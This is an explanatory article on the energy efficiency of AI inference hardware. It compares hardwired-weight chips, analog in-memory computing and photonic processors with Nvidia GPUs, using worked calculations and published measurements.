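Nobody has built these chips. In simulation, the system generates 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule, which Liu and colleagues describe as 1,047 times the efficiency of an H100. But their H100 produced only 45 tokens per second, so it was almost idle. OpenAI's tests of the same model give about 45 tokens per joule for a fully loaded GB200 and 85 for Jalapeño. OpenAI's figures count both input and output tokens, but the wired-in system processes both at the same rate, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

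The simulated design does better when users want fast answers. It can serve 216 users at about 1,160 tokens per second each without losing efficiency. A GB200's efficiency drops to 0.4 tokens per joule when it gives each user 535 tokens per second. Jalapeño still produces 23 tokens per joule at that speed, so most of the advantage over Nvidia's chip is available without fixing the weights in hardware.

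### When the model changes

A better model may appear before a fixed chip has earned back its cost. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that Llama 3.1, which dates from mid-2024, was already old when Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026. To keep the cost of switching models down, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each new model. The company says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months.

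A short life raises the yearly cost of hardware. If a GPU lasts five years and a fixed chip stays useful for one, the fixed chip saves money only if it costs less than a fifth as much for the same output. At Taalas's claimed factor of 20, it would still cost a quarter as much per year, and it would break even if it lasted three months. But that factor probably assumes few users per GPU. If the hardware saving is only a factor of 5, a one-year life cancels it.

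Liu and colleagues' design would also need a lot of customers. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each update of the weights $44.3 million. With two updates over three years, the fixed costs come to $273 million. That works out to about $11.50 per million tokens with one system in use and 12 cents with 100, not counting the cost of making and running the chips.

New weights are easier to accommodate than a new kind of model. Dally's example is DeepSeek V3, which compressed the attention cache in a way that a chip hardwired for standard attention could not have used. As Nvidia's chief scientist, he has an interest in defending programmable chips, but the low overhead of control circuits supports his argument. A fixed chip mainly saves memory accesses, and a GPU also needs fewer weight fetches per user when it serves many users at once.

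AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and wants to use its chips beside GPUs rather than in place of them. The chips make sense for small models that stay in use for a long time, or for customers who will pay for very fast answers. For the largest models, which developers replace every few months, fixed weights are a poor investment unless progress in AI slows.

### The accelerator wall

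Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton, argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialisation gives mostly one-time gains. They used data on thousands of chips to separate the improvement due to better transistors from that due to better design, and studied video decoders, graphics chips, image-recognition circuits and Bitcoin miners. There are a limited number of ways to lay out a fixed task in silicon. Once designers have found the good ones, further gains depend on more or better transistors, and stop when transistors stop improving.

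Dally's breakdown fits this argument. Shorter formats, complex instructions and sparsity together made Blackwell about 830 times faster than the K20X. Even with further gains from 1-bit numbers (a factor of 4), removing the remaining instruction overhead (1.1) and sparser models (2), chips would become only about 9 times faster. Without the gain from 1-bit numbers, which is doubtful, they would become 2.2 times faster.

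In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues were more hopeful, arguing that software, algorithms and simpler hardware could keep computers improving after Moore's law ends. In their best-known example, a simple Python program took seven hours to multiply two large matrices. After they rewrote it in C and tuned it to the processor, it took 0.41 seconds, making it more than 60,000 times faster. They expected such gains to come unevenly, from work on particular problems.

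AI developers cannot repeat that gain, because their matrix programs are already well tuned. Leiserson and colleagues' fastest version reached about 40% of the processor's peak speed, while Epoch AI found AI chips running at about 65% of peak arithmetic and 30% of peak bandwidth. Perfect software could speed up arithmetic by a factor of about 1.5 and memory-limited work by about 3.3. New chips usually start further from their peak. Nvidia's engineers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster in six months through software alone, but such gains bring a chip closer to its peak without raising that peak.

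Leiserson and colleagues' argument is stronger for algorithms and whole-system design. DeepSeek V3 needs less arithmetic for the same quality of answer, and Jalapeño does more work per watt by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. The accelerator wall applies to a fixed calculation, but AI developers keep changing the calculations they run. Each change can give chip designers something new to optimise, as long as their chips are flexible enough to run it.

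## Analog computing inside memory

In analog in-memory computing, a memory array multiplies by the weights it stores, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them first. The array represents numbers as voltages and currents instead of bits. This saves most of the energy needed to move weights, but converting signals between analog and digital form takes additional energy. Arrays built so far use roughly as much energy per operation as the best digital chips. Claims of thousandfold or larger gains come from simulations and projections.

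### How an array multiplies a matrix by a vector

The array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores one weight as its conductance, the current it passes per volt. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages, and each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents from all the devices in a column add up in the column's shared wire.

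Suppose a two-by-two array has the following conductances, in microamperes per volt:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (input 0.1 volts) | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 (input 0.2 volts) | 3 | 4 |

The column currents are then:

column 1: 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 microamperes

column 2: 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.9 microamperes

These two currents are the product of the matrix and the vector. The array does all four multiplications and both additions at once, and a larger array does many thousands. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually store each weight in two devices and subtract one current from the other.

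Several kinds of memory can hold the weights without power, including flash, phase-change memory and resistive memory. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a glassy state and a crystalline state that conducts better. Resistive memory forms or breaks a thin conducting filament.

### What the converters cost

Fetching weights from HBM takes far more energy than the arithmetic, and an array that holds the weights avoids it. But the rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert each input into a voltage and each column's current back into bits. The second conversion uses more energy than the first. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025) report in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* that the converters that perform it use up to 60% of the energy in state-of-the-art designs.

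Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024), in *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, give a formula based on the most efficient converters:

energy per conversion = (100 × bits + 0.001 × 4^bits) femtofarads × voltage²

One conversion serves a whole column. In an array with 256 rows, that is 256 multiplications and 256 additions. At 0.9 volts, the formula gives:

| Bits | Energy per conversion (picojoules) | Energy per operation with 256 rows (femtojoules) |
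|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 55 | 108 |

Rubin uses about 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation in total. Compared with that, an 8-bit converter appears to use very little energy, but a 13-bit converter uses too much. Thirteen bits is a realistic requirement for an exact answer. As *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) points out, a column of 256 devices with 32 levels each can produce about 8,000 different sums, and it takes 13 bits to tell them apart.

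Designers therefore accept some error. Kavishwar and Shanbhag studied columns in which every input and weight is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum of 256 products then averages 64 and nearly always falls between 43 and 85, so a converter that covers the whole range from 0 to 256 rarely uses most of its levels. In simulations, their method of choosing the levels needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and still reduced the mean squared error by a factor of four.

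### Why each extra bit takes four times the energy

The term 4^bits in the formula comes from thermal noise. Suppose a circuit holds a number as a voltage between 0 and V on a capacitor of capacitance C. To represent *b* bits, it needs 2^b levels, spaced V ÷ 2^b apart. The random motion of electrons shifts the voltage by about √(kT ÷ C), where kT is the same thermal energy as in the Landauer limit. If the spacing has to be six times this noise to keep errors rare:

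V ÷ 2^b = 6 × √(kT ÷ C)

C × V² = 36 × kT × 4^b

The left side of the second equation is the energy needed to charge the capacitor, so each additional bit quadruples that energy. A higher voltage doesn't help, because the smaller capacitor it allows takes the same energy to charge. At room temperature the minimum is about 0.01 picojoules for 8 bits, 2.5 for 12 bits and 640 for 16 bits. The noise term in Sun and colleagues' formula is only about five times this minimum, so better engineering can't reduce it much.

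Designers make a digital circuit more precise by adding wires and gates. According to *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026), going from 8 to 16 bits doubles the resources needed for a digital addition but multiplies those needed for an analog one by 65,536.

Analog computing loses its advantage over digital somewhere between 7 and 10 bits of precision. *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024) puts the best range for analog at 3 to 8 bits. Digital circuits are better at 1 or 2 bits because they are simple, and at 10 bits or more because analog circuits are noisy. *Prospects and applications of photonic neural networks* (2021) places the crossover at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10,000. If that is a ratio of powers, the signal's amplitude is 100 times the noise's, which corresponds to between 6 and 7 bits.

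Modern AI models tolerate numbers this short, but digital chips gain more from them than analog ones do. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy a digital multiplier uses about fourfold. By Sun and colleagues' formula, it cuts the energy a converter uses only 2.2-fold, because below 10 bits, keeping noise low no longer takes most of the energy.

### What researchers have measured

In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) built an analog chip from flash memory and compared it with earlier designs. The efficiencies in the table are for the arrays and the circuits directly around them, not a complete computer.

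| Chip | Memory | Weights (millions) | Operations per joule | Test | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip (2023) | Phase-change | 8.5 | 2.0 × 10^13 | Speech recognition | 0.9 |
| IBM HERMES (2023) | Phase-change | 4 | 9.8 × 10^12 | Small images, 10 classes | 0.9 |
| Mythic (2022) | Flash | 76 | 5.2 × 10^12 | Detecting body poses | – |
| IBM and Micron (2026) | Stacked flash | 24 | 4.2 × 10^12 | Small images, 10 and 100 classes | 0.4 and 3.2 |
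| Digital design (2026) | SRAM | 0.1 | 6.3 × 10^13 | – | – |

Rubin does 1.5 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, including the energy used by its memory and its links to other chips. IBM's speech chip is the only analog design that is more efficient. In its more precise mode, HERMES does 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. The H100 does slightly better at 8 bits. HERMES uses 14-nanometre transistors, which are several generations older than those in Rubin and the H100, so a newer version could be more efficient.

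The most efficient design in the table is digital. It puts ordinary logic next to each SRAM cell, so it avoids moving weights without needing converters. But it holds very few weights, and its efficiency figure excludes the energy for loading new ones. Sun and colleagues also modelled complete processors of both kinds and found that analog can be more efficient on layers that fill a large array, while digital is better on layers that use only a small part of one. A peak figure for a single array doesn't reflect this difference because it assumes that the array is always full.

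Companies have mostly aimed analog chips at small devices. The start-up Mythic presented a chip in 2020 that does up to 2.5 × 10^13 operations per second on 3 to 4 watts, according to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*. It holds up to 80 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 70B has. EnCharge AI adds up charge on metal capacitors instead of currents through memory devices. Manufacturers can control the size of a capacitor very precisely, so EnCharge's cells vary less.

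### Noise, drift and variation

Devices on the same chip never behave identically. To program a weight, the chip adjusts the device, reads it, and repeats until the conductance is close to the target, but some error remains. Each reading adds noise, and the conductance of phase-change memory falls over time. Calibration can correct errors that affect a whole column in the same way, but not random ones.

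The main remedy is to retrain the model to tolerate errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, tested this on two small language models. They had each original model write 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate it while adding random noise to the copy's weights. They also clipped the largest weights so that the others could use more of each device's range. They tested the models on a simulated analog chip, using the programming errors measured on HERMES, rather than on a real one.

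| Average score on nine tests | Phi-3-mini (over 3 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Original model with analog noise | 62.0% | 35.7% |
| Retrained model with analog noise | 66.2% | 40.9% |

Retraining recovered about half of the loss. It also made the results more predictable. With noise, the retrained Phi-3-mini scored 71.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Its score varied by about 1 point between simulated chips instead of 8. The retraining took 96 older GPUs about 230 hours, or 22,000 GPU-hours, which is little compute per user if many users share the result.

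The retrained Phi-3-mini did just as well on digital hardware with weights rounded to 4 bits, scoring 66.6%. A buyer should therefore compare an analog chip with a 4-bit digital one, not with the 16-bit hardware that many analog papers use as a baseline.

Results for larger models are similar but also simulated. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that an analog Llama 3.1 8B would score 76.2% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, right after programming and before any drift. The digital version scores 78.9%. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language models used only 1 to 3 billion weights. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) leaves tests on physical chips and whole systems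 to future work.

Designers can also keep the most sensitive parts of the model digital. *Attention Under Attack* (2026) found that noise does the most damage in the layers that produce the queries, keys and values for attention. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, are fairly robust.

### Rewriting the memory

Most of these memories are slow to write, and writing wears them out, so they are a poor choice for training, which changes every weight at every step. They are better suited to running a finished model, because the chip can write the weights once and then only read them. To adapt the model to a new task, the method in *Efficient transformer adaptation* keeps the analog weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights outside the array.

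Attention is harder to handle because the keys and values change with every token. Büchel and colleagues assume that digital circuits compute attention with 16-bit numbers. In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (2025), Leroux, Manea and colleagues propose using gain cells instead. A gain cell stores a number as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor turns the capacitor's voltage into a current without draining the charge. The chip can rewrite a cell in about 10 nanoseconds.

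In this design, one set of arrays holds the keys of the last 1,024 tokens and another holds the values. The first set multiplies the keys by the new token's query. It sends the results to the second set as pulses whose lengths represent numbers, so the chip needs no converter between the two. A digital counter measures the final pulses. The inputs have 4 bits, the stored numbers 3 and the outputs 5. With this attention and some retraining, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 41.8% on average, compared with 43.0% for the original. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for its original.

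In circuit simulations, the gain cells use 6.1 nanojoules per token for each attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in parallel). Leroux and colleagues calculate that this is 70,000 times less than an H100 uses, but the gap is probably so large mostly because the GPU had very little work to do. For their 2024 preprint, they measured two other Nvidia GPUs, each running only twelve small attention heads. A fairer baseline is the energy needed to read the data. With 8-bit keys and values, a GPU has to read about a million bits per head for each token. Reading them from HBM4 takes about 3.1 microjoules, roughly 500 times what the gain cells use.

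A 500-fold saving would still be very large, and it would not shrink as more users share the chip, because each user has a separate cache. Storage is the difficulty, because the charge in ordinary silicon decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. A chip that gives each user 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so it would lose 98% of the charge before it read the data again. Cells with oxide transistors can hold their charge for seconds, but they are less mature.

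Gain cells also take a lot of space. The cache for one 8,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 70B contains 1.3 billion numbers. At one square micrometre per cell, the size Leroux and colleagues assume for oxide transistors, the cache would fill 1,300 square millimetres, most of the logic area of a B200. Cells in ordinary silicon would need 19 times that area. The same cache fits in about $21 worth of HBM. Leroux and colleagues project that stacking the cells in 12 layers would reduce their area roughly twelvefold, not counting the control circuits.

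### Fitting a large model

A model with a trillion weights would fill about 240,000 HERMES chips. The best solution so far to this density problem is the stacked flash of Narayanan and colleagues, who bonded a logic chip to a flash wafer with many layers of cells. They reached about 5 million weights per square millimetre, more than 100 times the density of HERMES. At that density, a trillion weights would need about 200,000 square millimetres, the same area as the logic dies of 125 Blackwell GPUs.

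That silicon would do much less arithmetic than the GPUs. The flash chip uses only one layer of each array at a time and does 5.8 × 10^11 operations per second per square millimetre. Blackwell does about 11 times as many at 4 bits. The flash cells take up only about a twentieth of the chip's effective area, and converters, input circuits and control logic fill the rest. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink these circuits by removing features that only a prototype needs.

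The disadvantage is smaller in dollars than in silicon, because 14-nanometre wafers are cheaper than the ones Nvidia uses, and a chip that holds its own weights needs less HBM. Neither IBM nor Micron has published a price, so the cost per operation is unknown. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) suggests building analog hardware for one fixed model, because such hardware could store weights more densely. The chip would become obsolete along with its model, like Taalas's digital chips.

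### From one array to a whole system

How much energy an analog chip saves depends on how many users share each weight. The stacked-flash chip uses 0.48 picojoules to multiply by a weight and add the result. Rubin uses 0.13 picojoules, plus 12 picojoules to fetch the weight from HBM, which it can spread over all the users it serves at once:

Rubin's energy per user = 0.13 + 12 ÷ number of users

With one user, the flash chip uses about 1/25 as much energy as Rubin. The two are equal at about 35 users, and beyond that Rubin is more efficient. The estimate is rough because the number formats differ and the flash figure covers only the array and its circuits.

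The break-even point is higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If each token needs a twentieth of the weights, Rubin has to serve about 700 users for each weight to be used by an average of 35. Büchel and colleagues cite a projection that stacked analog memory could run such models with up to a thousand times less energy than GPUs. Judging by the measured chip, a saving that large is unlikely in a busy data center, though analog could still save a lot of energy on devices with a single user.

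The advantage disappears if the weights don't stay in the array. SRAM takes up too much area for one chip to hold a whole language model, so an analog chip made from it has to keep loading new weights. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) predicts that lower-energy arithmetic will help most in prefill, when the chip uses each weight for many tokens. In decode, the energy used to move weights makes the saving a smaller share of the total.

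Digital parts limit the savings too. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), they can use most of the energy if only a fraction of the model runs in analog arrays. If the layers that used two-thirds of a system's energy were moved to analog arrays and then used none, the total would fall only threefold. Even in Leroux and colleagues' simulated attention circuit, digital control and routing use 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules.

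Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware beyond digital CMOS, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below present systems. Some analog schemes reach the target, but only at the level of individual devices. Rubin, running at full speed and 4 bits, is already within the range at 66 femtojoules per operation, so meeting the target would improve on the best digital hardware by at most a factor of about 66.

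Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by sending signals only when something changes, face a similar problem with cost. Intel's Loihi 2, a digital example, does 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about the same as Rubin. But *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists its speed at only 3.4 × 10^13 operations per second. It would take 117 Loihi 2 chips, with more than four times as much silicon in total, to match an H100 on the same list. Mamaluy and colleagues add that digital neuromorphic chips have no advantage at the transistor level. They save energy by skipping work, so the gain depends on how much of a task they can skip.

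## Computing and communicating with light

Lightmatter, an American company, has built one of the most advanced photonic processors, a chip package that calculates with light. It does about half as many 16-bit operations per joule as Nvidia's Rubin and about a thirty-third as many per square millimetre as Nvidia's Blackwell. Light is more promising for carrying data between chips. Nvidia and Broadcom were shipping small numbers of a new kind of optical network switch by mid-2026.

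### How light multiplies a matrix by a vector

One method uses interferometers. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer takes in two beams of light, splits each between two paths, delays the light in one path by a fraction of a wavelength, and recombines the beams. If the incoming waves have heights *a* and *b*, the outgoing ones are:

output 1 = a × cos θ − b × sin θ

output 2 = a × sin θ + b × cos θ

The delay sets the angle θ. If the inputs are 3 and 4, and θ has a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, the outputs are 0 and 5. The device has multiplied the inputs by a two-by-two matrix, and the total power (the sum of the squares) is still 25.

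Any larger matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and a mesh of interferometers can do all three. A 64-by-64 matrix needs about 4,096 interferometers, one for each number in the matrix.

The other method uses brightness. Each input sets the brightness of a light source, each weight sets how much light a pixel lets through, and a detector adds up the light from many pixels. If sources of brightness 4 and 6 shine through pixels that pass 50% and 25% of the light, the detector receives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Brightness, like conductance, cannot be negative, so these machines also handle positive and negative weights separately.

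Light loss limits the size of interferometer meshes. In a 64-by-64 mesh, light crosses about 128 interferometers. If each loses 1% of the light, 28% gets through. In a 1,000-by-1,000 mesh, light crosses about 2,000 interferometers, and only two billionths of it gets through. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which the laser power must rise in proportion to this loss and doubles with each extra bit of output precision.

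### Why wider matrices take less energy per operation

Like the electrical arrays in the previous section, optical multipliers are analog, and wide matrices spread the cost of their converters over more multiplications. A *d*-by-*d* matrix takes *d*² multiplications but only *d* inputs and *d* outputs:

energy per multiplication = (energy to load an input + energy to read an output) ÷ d + energy of the light

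The light energy needed per product also falls as *d* grows. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that expects N photons typically counts about √N too many or too few. Ten thousand photons therefore give an error of 1%, whether they come from 100 products or from 10,000. With 10,000 products, each needs only one photon, which carries less than 10^-18 joules.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, estimate that data access and conversion take roughly 1 picojoule per bit. With their 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, each pair of an input and an output costs about 12 picojoules:

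| Width of the matrix (d) | Photons per multiplication, for a 1% error | Loading and reading, per multiplication (femtojoules) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 156 | 188 |
| 128 | 78 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.2 |

Rubin uses about 130 femtojoules for a 4-bit multiplication and addition, including its memory. An optical chip 64 inputs wide would use more than that on loading and reading alone. At a width of 10,000, it would use about a hundredth as much.

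### The projection in *Optical Transformers*

Anderson and colleagues ran multiplications from a small language model on an experimental machine with a display, a light modulator and detectors. The machine was too small and slow to run the whole model, so they measured its errors and built them into a simulation. The simulated models still predicted text nearly as well as digital ones. In separate simulations limited only by photon noise, the number of photons needed per multiplication fell almost in proportion to 1/*d*, as theory predicts.

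They then estimated the energy a full-size machine would need. For small models, it would use about as much as a digital chip. It would use about 140 times less than Nvidia's A100 for a model with 530 billion weights, and about 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights. They put the A100 at 300 femtojoules per multiplication and addition. Rubin uses about 260 at 8 bits and 130 at 4 bits, so for the 530-billion-weight model, the projected advantage over Rubin would be about 120-fold at 8 bits and 60-fold at 4 bits.

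The projection assumes hardware that nobody has built. Each optical unit would multiply a vector by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. The weights would stay in place permanently, and holding each one would take 5.6 microwatts. This adds little energy per multiplication only if the unit runs fast. At 10 billion multiplications per second, holding a weight adds 0.56 femtojoules to each multiplication. At a hundredth of that speed, it adds 56 femtojoules, nearly half of Rubin's total.

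A machine that held all 530 billion weights would therefore draw 3 megawatts just to keep them in place. To reach the projected efficiency, it would have to generate about 10 billion tokens per second, enough for 200 million simultaneous users at 50 tokens per second each. A smaller machine could load parts of the model in turn, but it would be slower and use more energy reloading data.

Attention has no fixed weights, so the machine would have to load both sets of numbers each time it multiplies them, which would use a lot of energy for little arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues expect this to matter less in larger models, where layers with fixed weights account for more of the computation.

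### The processors published in 2025

Three companies described working optical computers in *Nature* in 2025. Lightelligence's PACE and Lightmatter's Envise are photonic chips packaged with electronic ones. Microsoft's machine sends light through open space.

| | PACE (Lightelligence) | Envise (Lightmatter) | Analog optical computer (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix size | 64 × 64 | four of 128 × 128 | 16 × 16 |
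| Precision | 7.61 bits on average | 16-bit numbers with shared scale factors | 9-bit weights |
| Time per step (nanoseconds) | 3 | 2 | about 20 |
| Operations per second | up to 8 × 10^12 | 6.55 × 10^13 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| Power (watts) | – | 79.6 | – |
| Tasks | Optimization problems | Image recognition, language, Atari games | Small images, curve fitting, optimization |

The speeds for PACE and Microsoft's machine are calculated from the matrix size and the number of steps per second. PACE's figure uses the top clock speed of 1 gigahertz that Nature Asia reports. Envise's time per step is calculated from its speed using the same relationship.

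Only Envise has published figures for both speed and total power. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* gives 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power:

6.55 × 10^13 ÷ 79.6 = 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule

Rubin does 1.7 × 10^12 at 16 bits and 7.6 × 10^12 at 8 bits, or about 2 and 9 times as many. The 8-bit comparison is arguably fairer. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Envise reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on a set of small images, and digital chips usually get at least that close with 8 bits. Rubin's power also includes its HBM, while Envise's package holds only four photonic chips and their control chips.

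Still, Envise ran standard models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, without retraining. To do this, Lightmatter grouped numbers under shared scale factors, much as Nvidia does in its 4-bit format, and amplified the analog signal before converting it to digital so that the smallest differences were not lost. It also had to stabilize each of about a million photonic parts against changes in temperature. The whole package contains 50 billion transistors, five-eighths as many as an H100, but the H100 does 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second.

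PACE is fast in a different sense, in that it solves a single problem quickly. It repeatedly multiplies a vector of zeros and ones by a matrix until the answer settles, and each step needs the result of the one before. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it solves one such problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. A GPU can work on thousands of language-model users at once, so we can infer little from this result about the cost of running AI models.

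Microsoft's much smaller machine, described by Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, avoids repeated digital conversion. It passes the signal back and forth between light and analog electronics until the signal settles, and converts it to digital form only at the end. In image recognition, this optical loop used 256 weights, or 4,096 when the machine ran 16 small models in turn. An ordinary computer first had to shrink each image to 16 numbers, using 12,544 weights.

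Kalinin and colleagues project that a large version would do 5 × 10^14 operations per joule at 8 bits, more than 100 times as many as the H100. That is 66 times Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. The estimate assumes 25 optical modules that hold 100 million weights, run at 2 gigahertz and draw 800 watts in total. It applies only to models that repeat the same calculation until the result settles, which most language models don't do.

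### Results from 2026

The chips published in 2026 are mostly smaller. *LightIN* describes a photonic chip that multiplies by four-by-four matrices with 6.22-bit precision. It uses 1.875 picojoules per multiplication and addition, about 14 times as much as Rubin at 4 bits. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with nine inputs and three outputs, fitted into a standard server rack and run from PyTorch. With so few inputs and outputs, the converters' energy is spread over very few multiplications.

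Companies are building larger machines, but they have published less about them. Lightelligence, whose staff wrote the review by Liu, Hua and colleagues, released PACE in 2021. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) describes a later card, Tianshu, with a 128-by-128 matrix. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, Q.ANT showed a language model in November 2026 that uses light to compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. A lens computes Fourier transforms naturally, but most language models don't use them, so developers would have to change the model to suit the hardware.

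None of these machines comes close to the specifications in *Optical Transformers*. To meet them, Envise's matrices would have to be 78 times wider and its clock 20 times faster. Zhu and colleagues warn that published efficiencies for photonic chips differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some figures leave out the laser, the converters or the circuits that keep the parts calibrated.

### No cheap memory and few nonlinear functions

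Between matrix multiplications, an AI model applies nonlinear functions, such as setting every negative number to zero. Light is poorly suited to this because, as *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (2023) explains, beams pass through each other undisturbed in a vacuum. A device in which one beam controls another needs a special material or must convert the signal to electronic form. The same difficulty has held back optical transistors, which are also poor at restoring weakened signals and driving several other transistors.

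Penn Engineering describes a photonic chip that computes nonlinear functions by changing how light behaves inside it. But Anderson and colleagues estimate that these functions use little of the total energy even when a digital chip computes them, so computing them with light would save little unless the signal could also skip the conversions before and after.

The lack of optical memory is a more serious problem. Photons cannot be held in a memory cell as electrons can. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass fibre, so storing it for the 20 milliseconds between two tokens would take 4,000 kilometres of fibre. Optical processors therefore keep their intermediate results and attention caches in SRAM and DRAM, and convert the data between electrical and optical form each time they use it. Anderson and colleagues write that easy optical memory would remove many of the technology's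 drawbacks.

Even if optics eliminated the fifth of an H100's energy use that Ho and colleagues attribute to arithmetic, the chip would be only 1.25 times more efficient. Lightmatter makes a similar point, saying that moving data now takes at least as much energy and time as calculating.

### Optical parts are too large

A waveguide (the channel that carries light across a chip) cannot be much narrower than the light's wavelength, around a micrometre. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) puts the density of photonic chips at up to 10^6 components per square centimetre, compared with 10^10 transistors on electronic chips. Envise has only about 70,000 photonic components per square centimetre.

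Each of Envise's 128-by-128 matrices takes up 14 by 24.96 millimetres, or 21,000 square micrometres per weight. Together, its four photonic chips do 4.7 × 10^10 operations per second per square millimetre, compared with about 1.6 × 10^12 for Blackwell at 16 bits. Matching one Blackwell GPU at 16 bits would take 38 Envise processors, with a total of 53,000 square millimetres of photonic silicon and 1.9 trillion transistors. They would draw 3,000 watts, compared with Blackwell's 1,200.

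Photonic chips don't need the newest manufacturing processes, so their silicon is cheaper. Even if it cost a fifth as much per square millimetre as Blackwell's logic, the photonic silicon alone would cost about $6,200, almost as much as Epoch AI's estimate for making an entire B200, including memory and packaging. The control chips, lasers and 38 packages would add to that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,200-watt GPU uses about $5,300 of electricity in five years, so even a much more efficient photonic chip might not save enough electricity to cover its extra cost.

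There are several replies to the size argument. McMahon points out that a digital chip can switch only a few percent of its transistors per clock cycle without overheating, so the usable difference in density is smaller than 10,000-fold. A photonic part can also handle several colours of light at once. With 33 colours, Envise could in principle match Blackwell's density at 16 bits, but each colour needs its own modulators and detectors. Lightmatter's engineers think they could fit a 512-by-512 matrix on one chip. On the largest chip that a single lithography exposure allows, each weight in that matrix would take up about 3,300 square micrometres, 6.5 times less than now.

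Using the third dimension could help more. *The role of all-optical neural networks* (2023) suggests that optical chips could be stacked if they give off less heat than electronic ones. Microsoft's design sends light through open space onto a modulator with up to 4 million pixels, in a module about 4 centimetres across. The first versions would need separate modules for positive and negative weights, so the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take 35,000 modules. Microsoft expects to use parts that manufacturers already make for consumer products, but it has not published a price per module.

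### Optical links in the chip package

Lightmatter now concentrates on communication. The company opens its article on the photonic processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nearly all of Lightmatter's recent products are for this purpose.

Copper cables work well within a rack, but fast electrical signals fade after a metre or two, and faster ones fade sooner. Data centers therefore use optical fibre between racks. At each end of the fibre, a plug-in module called a transceiver converts between electricity and light. These modules sit at the edge of the network switch, so the electrical signal has to cross a circuit board to reach them, and extra circuits have to clean it up. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal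 travels a much shorter distance and needs less power.

McMahon gives about 10 watts for a transceiver that carries 400 gigabits per second. A link has one at each end and carries data both ways:

energy per bit = 20 ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^-11 joules

That is 25 picojoules per bit. 许超 (Xu Chao) of Wallstreetcn, citing TrendForce, reports that Broadcom's co-packaged switch uses up to 70% less power than plug-in modules, which would bring the figure down to about 7.5 at best. A short copper link takes roughly 5 picojoules per bit, nearly all of it in the circuits at its ends. Co-packaged optics can therefore send data much further than copper for a similar amount of energy, but it doesn't clearly save energy.

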